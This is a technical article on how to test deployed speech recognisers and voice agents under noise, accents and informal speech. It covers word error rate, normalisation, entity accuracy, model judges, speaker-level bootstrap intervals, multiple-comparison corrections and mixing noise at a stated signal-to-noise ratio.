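# Robustness testing of deployed voice AI under noise, accents and informal speech: methods and reporting standards

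## What a voice AI robustness test compares

Voice AI is software that processes human speech. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). A voice agent converses by speech and carries out tasks for the user, such as changing an order or moving money. Robustness testing measures how well either one keeps working when the audio is harder than the clean, carefully read recordings behind most published scores. For example, the speaker may be on a noisy street, have an accent that was rare in the training data, or hesitate and restart a sentence.

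*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech recognisers in four languages. In English, the average error was 4.1% on read sentences, 19.9% on spontaneous conversation, and 31.9% on the same conversations with simulated room echo added. A buyer would learn very little from the last figure alone, because most of that error was there before the echo. A useful test therefore compares results between conditions, and much of the skill is in choosing what to keep constant.

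### One request, two kinds of system

Engineers build voice agents in two main ways. In a cascade system, a recogniser transcribes the speech, a language model determines what to do based on the transcript, and a speech synthesiser turns the answer into audio. In a speech-to-speech system, one model takes in audio and produces audio with no transcript in between. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes both, along with a newer hybrid called GPT-Live, in which one model handles the spoken conversation while a separate backend does the reasoning and runs the tasks.

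Suppose a caller tells a bank's agent, "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna." In the cascade, the recogniser transcribes the sentence, the language model calls a tool (a function in the bank's software) with an amount and a payee, and the synthesiser speaks the confirmation. The speech-to-speech system takes in the sound and produces both the tool call and a spoken reply. In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) separate three things that bad audio can disrupt: what the agent understands, whom it follows and when it acts.

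Noise can make a voice system misunderstand a request. If it covers the end of "fifteen", the recogniser may write "fifty". The language model in a cascade receives only this text, so it cannot check the audio. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the cascade then chose the wrong object and the wrong action. A model working from the audio could often recover the intended meaning, but it also replaced "rap" with "rock" in a request it otherwise understood, where a cascade with a correct transcript kept the exact word. For a bank transfer, this second kind of error is probably more worrying, since understanding the general request is no use without the right amount.

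If a caller says "transfer fifty, sorry, fifteen pounds to Anna", a voice agent that acts too early may send fifty. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, played 100 human recordings full of hesitations and corrections to one cascade and five speech-to-speech systems. The speech-to-speech systems called a tool before the speaker had finished at rates from 10.8% (GPT-Realtime) to 41.6% (Grok). *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) attributes a turn-based rival's better scores on some measures to the absence of premature calls. But the cascade that Lin and colleagues tested started talking over the speaker in a third of cases, which suggests that it often mistook a pause for the end of the request. It completed only 17.6% of the tasks in which speakers corrected themselves, the lowest rate of the six systems, against 58.8%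 for GPT-Realtime, but this ranking is uncertain because both figures are based on only about twenty recordings.

The agent can also follow the wrong person. For example, a friend in the room says "no, fifty", and the agent treats this as the caller changing their mind. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Still Between Us?* with pairs of recordings that had identical words, spoken by two people in one version and by a single voice in the other. ChatGPT-4o-audio gave nearly the same answers to both, with a similarity of 0.89 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A cascade has no obvious advantage here, since a plain transcript does not record who spoke.

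For a tester, the practical difference between the designs is how much of the processing is visible. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Voice Agents* that a cascade's intermediate outputs make errors easier to locate, but that a cascade also passes errors from one stage to the next and loses tone of voice and overlapping speech. Models that work on sound directly can keep those cues but do not expose their intermediate decisions. If the bank's cascade wrongly sends fifty pounds, an engineer can check the transcript to see whether the recogniser or the language model made the error.

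The two designs may be more similar than their diagrams suggest. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared audio models that answer in text with cascades built on the same language model. When the audio model Ultravox and its matching cascade both misclassified the topic of a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct, so better speech recognition would not have helped.

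It is unsettled whether cascades or audio models cope better with noise. Billa's cascades, which used an older generation of models, held up better than the audio models. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found the reverse for noisy Korean questions. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on the same tool-calling tasks in both designs. The scores differed by no more than 1.5 points, and the cascade scored higher for one model and lower for two. A buyer therefore cannot infer robustness from the architecture and has to test the particular system.

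### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct reference transcript, using the fewest possible edits, and counts three kinds of error:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the reference

Recognition errors that produce the same word error rate (WER) can have different consequences. In the five-word request "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna", one substituted or deleted word gives a WER of 1/5, or 20%. If the recogniser writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen", Anna receives £35 too much. If it writes "Ana" instead of "Anna", the error may do no harm. If the line cuts out after "to", the name is missing, and the agent should ask who the money is for.

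Plain word error rate (WER) counts every word the same. Normalisation rules make spelling, numbers and punctuation uniform before scoring, which removes some of the harmless differences between transcripts. Other scores give more weight to the words that matter.

The scale also has no upper limit. A recogniser that adds words nobody said can make more errors than the reference has words. On Japanese recordings cut off mid-sentence, Tay and colleagues measured an error rate of 224.4% for Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model. (For Japanese, Chinese and Korean they counted characters instead of words.)

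### Changing one thing at a time

A matched comparison tests the same system on the same utterances or tasks with only one condition changed. The bank plays its recogniser a thousand clean requests, then the same thousand with café noise mixed in. Any rise in error beyond run-to-run variation must come from the noise. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, express the result as WER degradation:

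WER degradation = WER under the difficult condition − WER under the clean condition

Degradation is measured in percentage points. A recogniser can have a small degradation and still have a high error rate, as an example with two invented recognisers shows.

| | WER, clean | WER, café noise | WER degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| System B | 13% | 16% | 3 points |

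System A is the better choice for the café because it makes fewer errors there. System B is less sensitive to noise, since it would have made most of its café errors in a quiet room too. A's developers should therefore work on noise, and B's mainly on the errors that occur even in quiet. A may also lose its lead if the real café is louder than the test. Degradation on its own can make a bad system look robust, because a recogniser that gets every word wrong in silence can hardly do worse in noise.

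When Tay and colleagues passed English speech through a simulation of a standard landline, the average error rose by 6.3 points for read sentences and 0.6 points for conversations, compared with matched clean recordings. Conversations still had the higher error over the simulated line, at 20.5% against 10.4% for read sentences, so comparing only those two figures would wrongly suggest that the line does more damage to conversation.

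Noise can also change which system is more accurate. In Billa's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points more accurate than a cascade at judging whether a clean spoken sentence was positive or negative, but 5.6 points less accurate when background chatter was as powerful as the speech, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 decibels. Shah and colleagues found in 2024 that more accurate recognisers tend to be more robust, but the tendency is too weak for accuracy on clean speech to replace a robustness test. Among the English recognisers in their main comparison, Nvidia's Parakeet had the lowest error on clean speech (5.9%), yet it lost more accuracy on average under difficult conditions than Whisper large-v2, which had a clean error of 8.0%.

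The difference between two error rates isolates the effect of one condition only if the test sets match in other respects. For accented speech, Shah and colleagues subtracted the error rate on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, from the error rate on volunteers' recordings in the Common Voice collection. The two sets have different speakers, sentences and microphones, so the result mixes the effect of accent with every other difference between the sets.

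Testing a voice agent requires keeping more conditions the same. Ivry and colleagues start both runs from a fresh conversation with identical model settings, and fix in advance how a simulated caller (a program that plays the user) will respond if the agent asks a question. Comparing two designs requires similar controls. Billa found that comparing an audio model with a cascade built on a different language model made the designs look more different than they were. When the audio model Ultravox and the cascade used the same language model, their agreement on a commonsense quiz rose from 0.65 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

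### Natural recordings and altered ones

Testers can use audio recorded under difficult conditions, or they can alter clean recordings. *Denoising GER* (2025) uses CHiME-4, a dataset with both types of audio. It contains speech recorded on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and at a street junction, as well as clean speech mixed with noise from the same four places.

Natural recordings capture the speech and conditions of real use, including some that testers would not think to simulate. However, several possible causes of error can occur in the same recording. Shah and colleagues point out that Common Voice includes recordings with cheap microphones, background noise and non-native pronunciation, often without labels for which are present, so a poor score on it does not identify the cause. Natural recordings also usually lack a clean version of the same speech, which a strict matched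 comparison requires.

Altering clean recordings solves both problems, but the result may not resemble anything heard outside the laboratory. People in noisy places speak louder and more distinctly, which is known as the Lombard effect. A calm recording with noise mixed in lacks this effect, which can make a test too hard. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect*, a 2026 paper on synthesised speech, reports that clearer articulation lowered WER at the same SNR in restaurant chatter, overlapping speech and white noise.

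Fully synthetic speech, by contrast, tends to be too easy for recognisers. Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of real children's recordings in a childlike voice. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. Adding noise only partly fixes this. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers on 507 Turkish recordings and on synthetic copies of the same sentences. For one synthesiser whose speech was too easy, adding noise or echo brought the overall error close to the level on real recordings. But the synthetic copies became less accurate at showing which sentences were hard in the real recordings, with the correlation falling from 0.48 to about 0.40. A test set like that might give roughly the right average error while misleading engineers about which sentences cause problems.

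Tay and colleagues take a middle approach, applying controlled distortions to real human speech. To check realism, they asked people to transcribe samples from the finished benchmark. The listeners averaged 4.7% errors, so the speech was still intelligible. OpenAI recommends starting with synthetic requests, because they are easy to repeat exactly, then moving to human recordings and finally to whole conversations with a simulated caller. That order makes sense as long as testers don't stop after the first step. Laskar and colleagues call their own synthetic audio an optimistic proxy for real calls, so passing a test on such audio is weak evidence that a system will handle real calls.

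### Three questions to put to a system

The simplest test is whether the system recognised the speech correctly, which can be measured with word error rate (WER). WER suits recognisers and the first stage of a cascade. A speech-to-speech system may produce no transcript to score, so testers have to infer what it recognised from its behaviour.

Recognising a caller's words and taking the right action are separate outcomes, and a system can achieve either without the other. An agent that hears "fifty pounds" when the caller says "fifteen pounds", reads the amount back and accepts the correction has made a recognition error but still sends the correct amount. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) describes the reverse, in which an agent understands every word and picks the correct tool but fails because a bystander gave the command. The strongest evidence of whether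 the agent acted correctly is the state of the bank account afterwards, and checking it requires a task test. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked the actions a system had executed or the resulting state of the outside world.

A robustness test also compares error rates across groups of speakers. In the English tests by Tay and colleagues, GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate was 1.1% for older adults, 2.6% for speakers with non-native accents and 29.4% for children. An average over all three groups would depend mostly on how many children the testers included.

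Conditions are also harder to match in these group comparisons than in a noise test. Testers can play the same recording with and without added noise, but comparing children with adults requires different speakers, who often say different sentences into different microphones. In 2024, Shah and colleagues found that recognisers made more errors on average for women on LibriSpeech but more for men on recorded TED talks, so at least part of the gap must have come from the recordings.

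## Scoring transcripts and stating the uncertainty

To compute a word error rate (WER), someone writes a reference transcript, and software then normalises the reference and the recogniser's output, aligns the two texts and counts the differences. Each step involves choices that can change the WER by several percentage points. Many noise effects are no larger than that, so a tester who changes the scoring between conditions can easily mistake a scoring difference for an effect of noise.

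### The reference transcript

If a caller says "Transfer, um, fifteen pounds to Anna," a verbatim reference includes the "um", while a cleaned-up reference omits it because the caller didn't mean it as part of the request. Either can be right, because a speech therapist may need every stutter and someone dictating an email wants none.

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, used both the script and a transcript of what was actually said as references for 106 English messages that one person read aloud. The reader added, skipped or changed words in 85 of the messages. The two references differed by 4.2% of their words, so a recogniser that transcribed the speech perfectly would still have a WER of about 4% against the script. The choice of reference also affected the products' scores. Scored against the script, ElevenLabs' recogniser had a WER of 12.8% in a quiet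 room with its default settings and 5.1% with a setting that removes fillers, repeats and false starts. The audio was the same, so the improvement probably has little to do with better recognition.

McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, tested the effect in both directions by scoring 16 hours of podcasts against both verbatim and cleaned-up references. They added a third score that accepts either version wherever the two disagree.

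| WER on podcasts (2024) | Verbatim reference | Cleaned-up reference | Either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev, verbatim setting | 8.0% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| Rev, cleaned-up setting | 12.5% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's transcription service | 11.2% | 9.6% | 5.5% |

Rev's verbatim setting beats OpenAI by 3.2 points when the reference is verbatim but loses by 2.7 points when the reference is cleaned up. When either version is acceptable, the three are practically level. McNamara and colleagues work at Rev, whose transcribers wrote the references, and they expect this to favour Rev slightly. Accepting either version also has a weakness, since the scoring can join pieces of the two references into a sentence that no person would have written.

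Informal speech contains more fillers and restarts than read speech, so a mismatch in transcription style raises WER more on difficult recordings than on clean ones. A tester may mistake this difference for a failure of recognition. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) attributes about 60% of the reported WER to differences in style that lose no content. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) notes that many studies of stuttered speech use the intended words as the reference without saying so.

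A reference transcript can also be wrong. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to transcribe the spontaneous answers of their 57 speakers. If Gemini misrecognises an accented word, the scoring program counts an error against a recogniser that gets the word right, but not against one that makes the same mistake as Gemini. Only one of each speaker's 22 prompts was spontaneous, but those answers are the most natural speech in the dataset.

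### Normalisation

If the reference is "transfer um fifteen pounds to Anna" and the recogniser writes "Transfer 15 pounds to Anna.", the WER depends on how many normalisation rules the tester applies to both texts.

| Rules | Remaining differences | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Transfer", missing "um", "15", "Anna." | 4/6 = 67% |
| Ignore capitals and punctuation | missing "um", "15" | 2/6 = 33% |
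| Also write numbers as digits | missing "um" | 1/6 = 17% |
| Also drop fillers | none | 0/5 = 0% |

*Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023) gives a similar example from a language test: "he bought um twenty ga- games" scores 50%, 33% or 0%, depending on which of three sets of rules is used. The effect is also large over whole datasets. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the average WER fell from 21.8% with no normalisation to 11.3% after removing capitals and punctuation, and to 10.2% after a fuller set of replacements.

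Lenient rules are not always better. Someone who dictates "7" and gets "seven" has to correct it, so Mansoor and colleagues count that as an error. Koluguri, Meister and colleagues (2026) object in *Preference-ASR* that standard normalisers erase formatting differences that users care about. For the bank's agent, however, "15" and "fifteen" are equally good as long as the software treats both as the same amount.

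Many testers use the normaliser OpenAI released with its Whisper recogniser, and may not notice its faults. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, tested it on pairs of texts that a person would call identical. It turned "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", which gives a WER of 66% for a perfect transcript. One list of spoken numbers produced a WER of 500%, because the normaliser merged the reference's words into a single number but left the transcript's digits separate.

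Such cases are rare in ordinary speech, but number formats can still change a ranking. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on English parliamentary speech with and without a prompt that encouraged it to spell out numbers. The prompted version appeared slightly better when the reference also spelled out numbers (8.4% against 8.5%), but it was half a point worse after they normalised the numbers in the reference and the transcripts (8.4% against 7.9%).

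Outside English, the same tool does not convert numbers. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) found that it also strips vowel signs from languages such as Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, because it treats them like punctuation. Two different words can then look the same, which hides real errors. OpenAI's own paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), acknowledged that the normaliser might favour Whisper. On most datasets it performed much like an independent normaliser, but on a few it lowered Whisper's WER significantly more.

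The usual remedy is to score every system with the same program, as *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did for 86 systems. This makes the scores comparable, though a shared rule can still suit one system's style better than another's. Rules also cannot remove every difference of style. When McNamara and colleagues removed fillers, stutters, repetitions and phrases such as "you know" from the podcast transcripts, the OpenAI service's WER against the verbatim reference fell only from 11.2% to 9.2%, still far above the 5.5% it reached when a match with either reference was accepted.

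### Alignment and count

Finding the alignment with the fewest edits is routine for short clips. For long recordings, some programs use approximate methods to save time, which can give badly wrong results. McNamara and colleagues found that Nvidia's Canary-1B had a WER of 15.7% on company earnings calls when either of two references was accepted, higher than against either reference alone. Accepting either reference should never raise the WER, but the scoring program's approximate method had poorly aligned one file containing a long hallucination. Without that file, the WER was 6.7%.

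There are also two ways to combine errors across utterances, and *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) gives formulas for both. Pooling divides the total errors by the total reference words, so every word has equal weight. The other method averages the utterances' error rates, so every utterance has equal weight. Suppose the recogniser gets a caller's "yes" wrong, then makes one error in a 99-word sentence. The pooled WER is 2/100, or 2%, while the average is about 50%. Pooling is the usual choice, but it nearly hides errors on one-word answers, which are among the most important words in the call when an agent asks "Shall I send it?"

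Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so testers usually count characters instead:

character error rate (CER) = (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) / characters in the reference

CER gives partial credit for near misses, whether or not they matter. If a system transcribes "Anna" as "Ana" in "Transfer fifteen pounds to Anna", the WER is 20% but the CER is only 1/27, about 4%, ignoring spaces. Transcribing "fifteen" as "sixteen" changes two letters, so the CER is only 7% even though the payment is wrong. CER also tends to be lower than WER on the same speech (5.1% against 10.2% in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*), so a Chinese CER of 8% and an English WER of 8% do not mean equal performance. For speech that mixes languages, Tay and colleagues use a mixed error rate, which counts English by the word and Chinese, Japanese or Korean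 by the character.

Insertions can push any of these rates above 100%. In one of Tay and colleagues' recordings, the speech cuts off after "so Putin took the". A recogniser transcribed those four words correctly, then completed the sentence with sixteen words that were not spoken. Sixteen insertions over four reference words give a WER of 400%. A few outputs like this can dominate the average for a set of short clips, so it helps to list insertions separately from the other errors.

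### Values that must be exact

Entity accuracy is the share of critical values, such as names, codes and amounts, that a system captures correctly. Voice Code Bench, a test set from the company Besimple, measures it with 300 recordings of English workplace speech that contain 1,482 annotated values, including file paths and phone numbers. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (December 2026) reported that Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a word error rate near 10% on it. Despite these similar error rates, Whisper captured 87.31% of the values correctly and Parakeet 78.81%, a difference of about 126 values.

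Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), an August run of the same test on 17 systems, also found mismatches in the ranking. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro got slightly more words right than OpenAI's GPT Live Transcribe (94.5% against 94.1%) but far fewer values (77.1% against 91.4%). Even GPT Live Transcribe captured every value in only 67.7% of the recordings, since a recording contains about five values on average and one mistake fails the recording.

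The average also depends heavily on which values a test includes. Across the systems that Vals AI tested, dates, plain numbers and percentages were transcribed correctly 98–99% of the time, email addresses 62% and web addresses 46%. A bank whose callers mostly give dates should expect higher accuracy than the average, and a technical help desk lower accuracy. Either would learn more from a test built around the values its own callers give.

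Whisper large-v3 had nearly the same entity score in both runs, but its WER was about 10% in one and 5.8% in the other. The gap is probably due to normalisation, because Vals AI's scoring accepts either the spoken or the written form of a value.

#### The model judge

A speaker may say "dash dash dry run" for the computer option `--dry-run`, and a recogniser may write it either way, so an exact text comparison would reject a usable transcript. Voice Code Bench therefore uses a language model to judge whether the correct value can be recovered from the transcript. A phone number written as an unbroken string of digits passes, but a transcript with a missing underscore or a changed unit fails. Zhong and Bezzam use one fixed version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, so an update to the judge can't silently change the scores.

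A judge like this is given the right answer, so it may be too lenient and accept a garbled value that ordinary software could not repair. In one of Vals AI's examples, GPT-4o wrote "lakeroot" in a web address that should have contained "lakeroute". The judge was right to reject this, because the link would not work even though a person would see what was meant.

According to Vals AI, a human reviewer checked 200 decisions by the judge released with the benchmark and agreed with all of them. This is good evidence, but if the 200 were a random sample, a true error rate of up to about 1.5% would still be plausible. An error rate of 1.5% would affect about 22 of the 1,482 values, far too few to explain the gap between Whisper and Parakeet, but enough to reorder systems that are only half a point apart in Vals AI's ranking. Zhong and Bezzam report no audit of their own.

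Judges are less reliable on matters of opinion. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an audio model's ratings of voice agents with those of three people. The people's ratings of how well an agent handled accents barely correlated with each other (0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). They therefore provide no standard for judging the model's accuracy, and a finding that it "matches humans" on this question means very little. People agreed moderately on audio clarity (0.47), but the model agreed with them clearly less than they agreed with each other.

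A tester can score transcripts without a judge by listing the important terms in advance and checking for them with ordinary code. *MedWER* (2026) does this for medical speech. Anyone can reproduce such a score exactly, but the tester has to anticipate every term that matters, so the method suits drug names better than account numbers.

### Hallucination error rate

A hallucination is fluent text in a transcript that nobody spoke. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a speaker says "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper writes "Thank you." The WER is 100%, the same as for three misheard words, but a reader has no reason to doubt "Thank you," whereas a misheard phrase at least looks odd.

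Atwany and colleagues proposed a separate measure:

hallucination error rate (HER) = transcripts with a hallucination / all transcripts

The language model GPT-4o mini compared each transcript with its reference and classified it as containing a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. The new measure, the hallucination rate, did not always rise with word error rate (WER). Whisper large-v3 had a higher WER on recorded meetings than on US Supreme Court recordings (23.4% against 18.8%) but a lower hallucination rate (10.1% against 15.4%).

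Tay and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy for Nova 2, an older recogniser from Deepgram. On Chinese speech mixed with English, it had a mixed error rate of 33.7% and an HER of 68.4%. HER can be higher because it is a share of utterances rather than of words and characters, and errors in a third of the words and characters can easily affect two-thirds of the utterances. On the same recordings, Whisper Large V3 had a mixed error rate of 12.0% and an HER of 10.9%.

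Nova 2's hallucination rate of 68.4% probably overstates how often it invented content. Tay and colleagues say that recognisers often force mixed speech into one script, turning English words into similar-sounding Chinese characters that make no sense. The judge is given only text, so it may not be able to distinguish these errors from inventions. Tay and colleagues also count "no I can't" for "no I can" as a hallucination, which others would call a mishearing with serious consequences. The 68.4% is probably better read as the share of transcripts whose meaning was badly wrong, which is still a very poor result.

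The evidence for the judge is mixed. In Atwany and colleagues' check, two people gave the same label 71% of the time, and a person and GPT-4o mini 60% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 agreed more often with each other (78%) than either did with a person, which suggests that the models have some of the same labeling tendencies and that a second model is a weak check on the first. The check used only transcripts with a WER above 60%. One of the main reasons to measure HER is to find fluent inventions in transcripts that otherwise look good, but the judge's accuracy on those transcripts is unknown. A tester who relies on HER should have people label a sample that includes transcripts with a low WER.

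### Why speakers are the unit of resampling

Any score comes from a sample of speech, and a different sample would have given a different one. Testers usually estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program draws utterances at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then calculates the word error rate (WER) for that new set. It does this thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

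This procedure wrongly assumes that the utterances are independent. If a recogniser transcribes one person's accent poorly, it will make errors in most of that person's sentences, so the fiftieth sentence adds much less information than the first. Resampling whole speakers, each with all of their utterances, solves this problem. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes this as standard practice in evaluating speech systems, although many papers still resample individual utterances.

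A rough calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a test has n words, with m words from each speaker, and errors on two words from the same speaker have a correlation of ρ. The test is then about as informative as a smaller number of independent words:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For example, a test set might have 10,000 words, 500 from each of 20 speakers, with a WER of 10% and a correlation of only 0.02 between errors on the same speaker's words. The effective sample size is 10,000 divided by 1 + 499 × 0.02 (about 11), or about 900 words. If WER is treated as a simple proportion, the 95% interval is ±1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / sample size). Accounting for the correlation widens it from about ±0.6 to ±1.9 percentage points.

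| Test set | Effective sample | 95% interval around a WER of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words, wrongly treated as independent | 10,000 | ±0.6 points |
| 10,000 words from 20 speakers | about 900 | ±1.9 points |
| 20,000 words from the same 20 speakers | about 950 | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 words from 40 speakers | about 1,700 | ±1.4 points |

Recording twice as much speech from the same 20 speakers adds almost nothing to the effective sample, which can never exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000 words, however long they talk. Doubling the number of speakers helps a good deal, even if the total amount of audio stays the same. With a fixed recording budget, this is a strong argument for short sessions with many speakers over long sessions with a few.

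Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested the ordinary and blockwise bootstraps on simulated errors, where they knew the true difference between two systems. With 30 utterances per block, the ordinary method's "95%" intervals contained the true difference 78% of the time when the correlation within blocks was 0.05, and 41% of the time when it was 0.4. Resampling whole blocks raised this to about 95% in every case. On real meetings, the blockwise interval was about twice as wide as the ordinary one, but the 1.8-point improvement they were testing was still clear.

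Smaller differences may be hard to distinguish from chance when speakers are resampled instead of utterances. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares error rates for Black and white Americans using intervals from resampled utterances. For Granite-Speech-2B, the rates were 13.4% and 10.0%, and the intervals did not overlap. If resampling speakers doubled the width of the intervals, as it did for Liu and Peng's meetings, that gap would be close to the limit of what chance could produce. Whisper-small's 8-point gap would still be clear.

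Resampling cannot estimate variation between speakers when a test has only one. Mansoor and colleagues used a single reader for all their English messages and state that their intervals describe variation between messages, not between people. To check whether their whispering result was general, they ran the systems on another collection with 107 speakers, which was more informative than any statistical analysis of the first test could be. The four systems that had dropped many of the reader's whispered words also dropped 7% to 31% of these speakers' words, while six others dropped less than 2%.

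*Neyshekar* (2026) presents a Persian test set with 30 contributors and notes that confidence intervals from so few people are wide. Some public datasets do not identify their speakers. For these, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates from the data which utterances depend on each other, then resamples them in groups. Results for voice agents also vary between runs, since the same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

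### Paired tests

Suppose two recognisers have WERs of 10% and 9% on the 20-speaker test, each with an interval of about ±1.9 points. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* warns against concluding from the overlapping intervals that the systems are equally good. Most of the uncertainty comes from which speakers happened to be in the test, and both recognisers were tested on the same ones. If several of those speakers mumble, both WERs rise together and the difference between them may hardly change.

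In each round of a paired bootstrap test, the program draws one set of speakers, scores both systems on it and records the difference. If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.9 across samples, the interval for the difference is about ±0.9 points, so the one-point gap is just distinguishable from zero. If each system had been tested on different speakers, the interval would be about ±2.8 points, too wide to distinguish the same gap from zero.

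The same method works for one system under two conditions. To put an interval on WER degradation, the tester draws the same speakers for the clean and noisy versions, which is another advantage of a matched comparison. A paired interval can still be wide. On the whispered speech in Mansoor and colleagues' recordings, Zoom's recogniser had a WER 25.8 points higher than GPT-Live-Transcribe's, with an interval from 10.3 to 51.7. There is little doubt that GPT-Live-Transcribe did better on this reader's whispering, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because only 16 messages were whispered.

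### Many comparisons at once

Robustness tests produce many comparisons. Testing seven recognisers on five distortions in four languages, roughly the acoustic part of Tay and colleagues' benchmark, gives 140 combinations. If no distortion had any effect and the tester checked each combination at the usual 5% significance level, about seven would appear significant by chance. Even with only 13 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 49%.

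The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm in the group of comparisons. The tester sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no real difference, from smallest to largest. With 13 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/13, the next below 0.05/12, and so on. Once a comparison fails, it and all those after it count as unproven. Mansoor and colleagues call a difference clear only if it passes this correction and its paired interval excludes zero.

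With dozens of tests, Holm's method can miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more permissive because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i divided by the number of tests, and treats every result up to that rank as significant. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026), a study of speech disorders, applied the procedure to 62 tests, and 43 of the 52 tests on individual datasets remained significant.

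The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a first search for weak points, where a false alarm leads only to another test. Holm's procedure is safer when a single comparison will decide which system a bank buys. Neither helps if the tester tries several normalisers or subgroups and reports only the most striking result, because the correction then covers too few comparisons. The tester has to choose the comparisons and the scoring rules before looking at the scores.

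## Adding noise, echo and phone-line distortion

A tester who mixes café noise into clean recordings of a bank's callers can set the noise level exactly, but it is easy to report that level ambiguously.

### Mixing noise at a stated level

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech, Ps, with the power of the noise, Pn. Power here is the average of the squared sample values.

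SNR = 10 × log10(Ps / Pn)

At 10 decibels (dB) the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at 20 dB a hundred times. To reach a target SNR, the program multiplies the noise by a gain g and adds it to the speech:

g = √(Ps / (Pn × 10^(SNR/10)))

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01, the café noise has a power of 0.0025, and the target is 10 dB. Then g is √(0.01 / 0.025), or 0.63. The scaled noise has a power of 0.63² × 0.0025 = 0.001, a tenth of the speech power, which matches the 10 dB target.

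Shah and colleagues pick a random noise recording for each utterance, cut it if it is longer than the speech and repeat it if it is shorter. The sum of speech and noise can exceed the largest value an audio file can hold, which would add a second distortion. *Auditory-Feedback-Conditioned Flow TTS for Implicit Lombard Adaptation* (2026) avoids this by turning down the whole mixture, which lowers speech and noise equally and so keeps the SNR the same.

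The formula doesn't specify which part of the recording counts as speech. If half of a clip is silent, the average speech power over the whole file is half the power while the caller is talking. A signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB over the whole file is then 13 dB while the caller is talking. If three-quarters of the clip is silent, the difference is 6 dB. Two testers can therefore both report 10 dB and run tests of different difficulty. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) measures power only where the recording is not silent, which is the safer choice for conversations with long pauses.

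They added white noise at fixed amplitudes, so a quiet speaker got a worse SNR than a loud one. *PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) reports a test with "-10dB background white noise". This could be an SNR, with noise ten times as powerful as the speech, or it could mean noise 10 dB below the speech, a hundred times weaker than in the first reading. The second reading seems more likely, because the recogniser CrisperWhisper's error on the paper's Indian speaker rose only from 4.1% to 9.5%. Even Shah and colleagues give two ranges for their environmental noise, 10 to 40 dB in the main text and 0 to 30 dB in the appendix.

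Noise already in the "clean" recording also lowers the final SNR. If a recording has an SNR of 15 dB and the tester adds noise at 20 dB SNR, the combined SNR is about 13.8 dB, and most of the noise in this nominal 20 dB test comes from the original recording.

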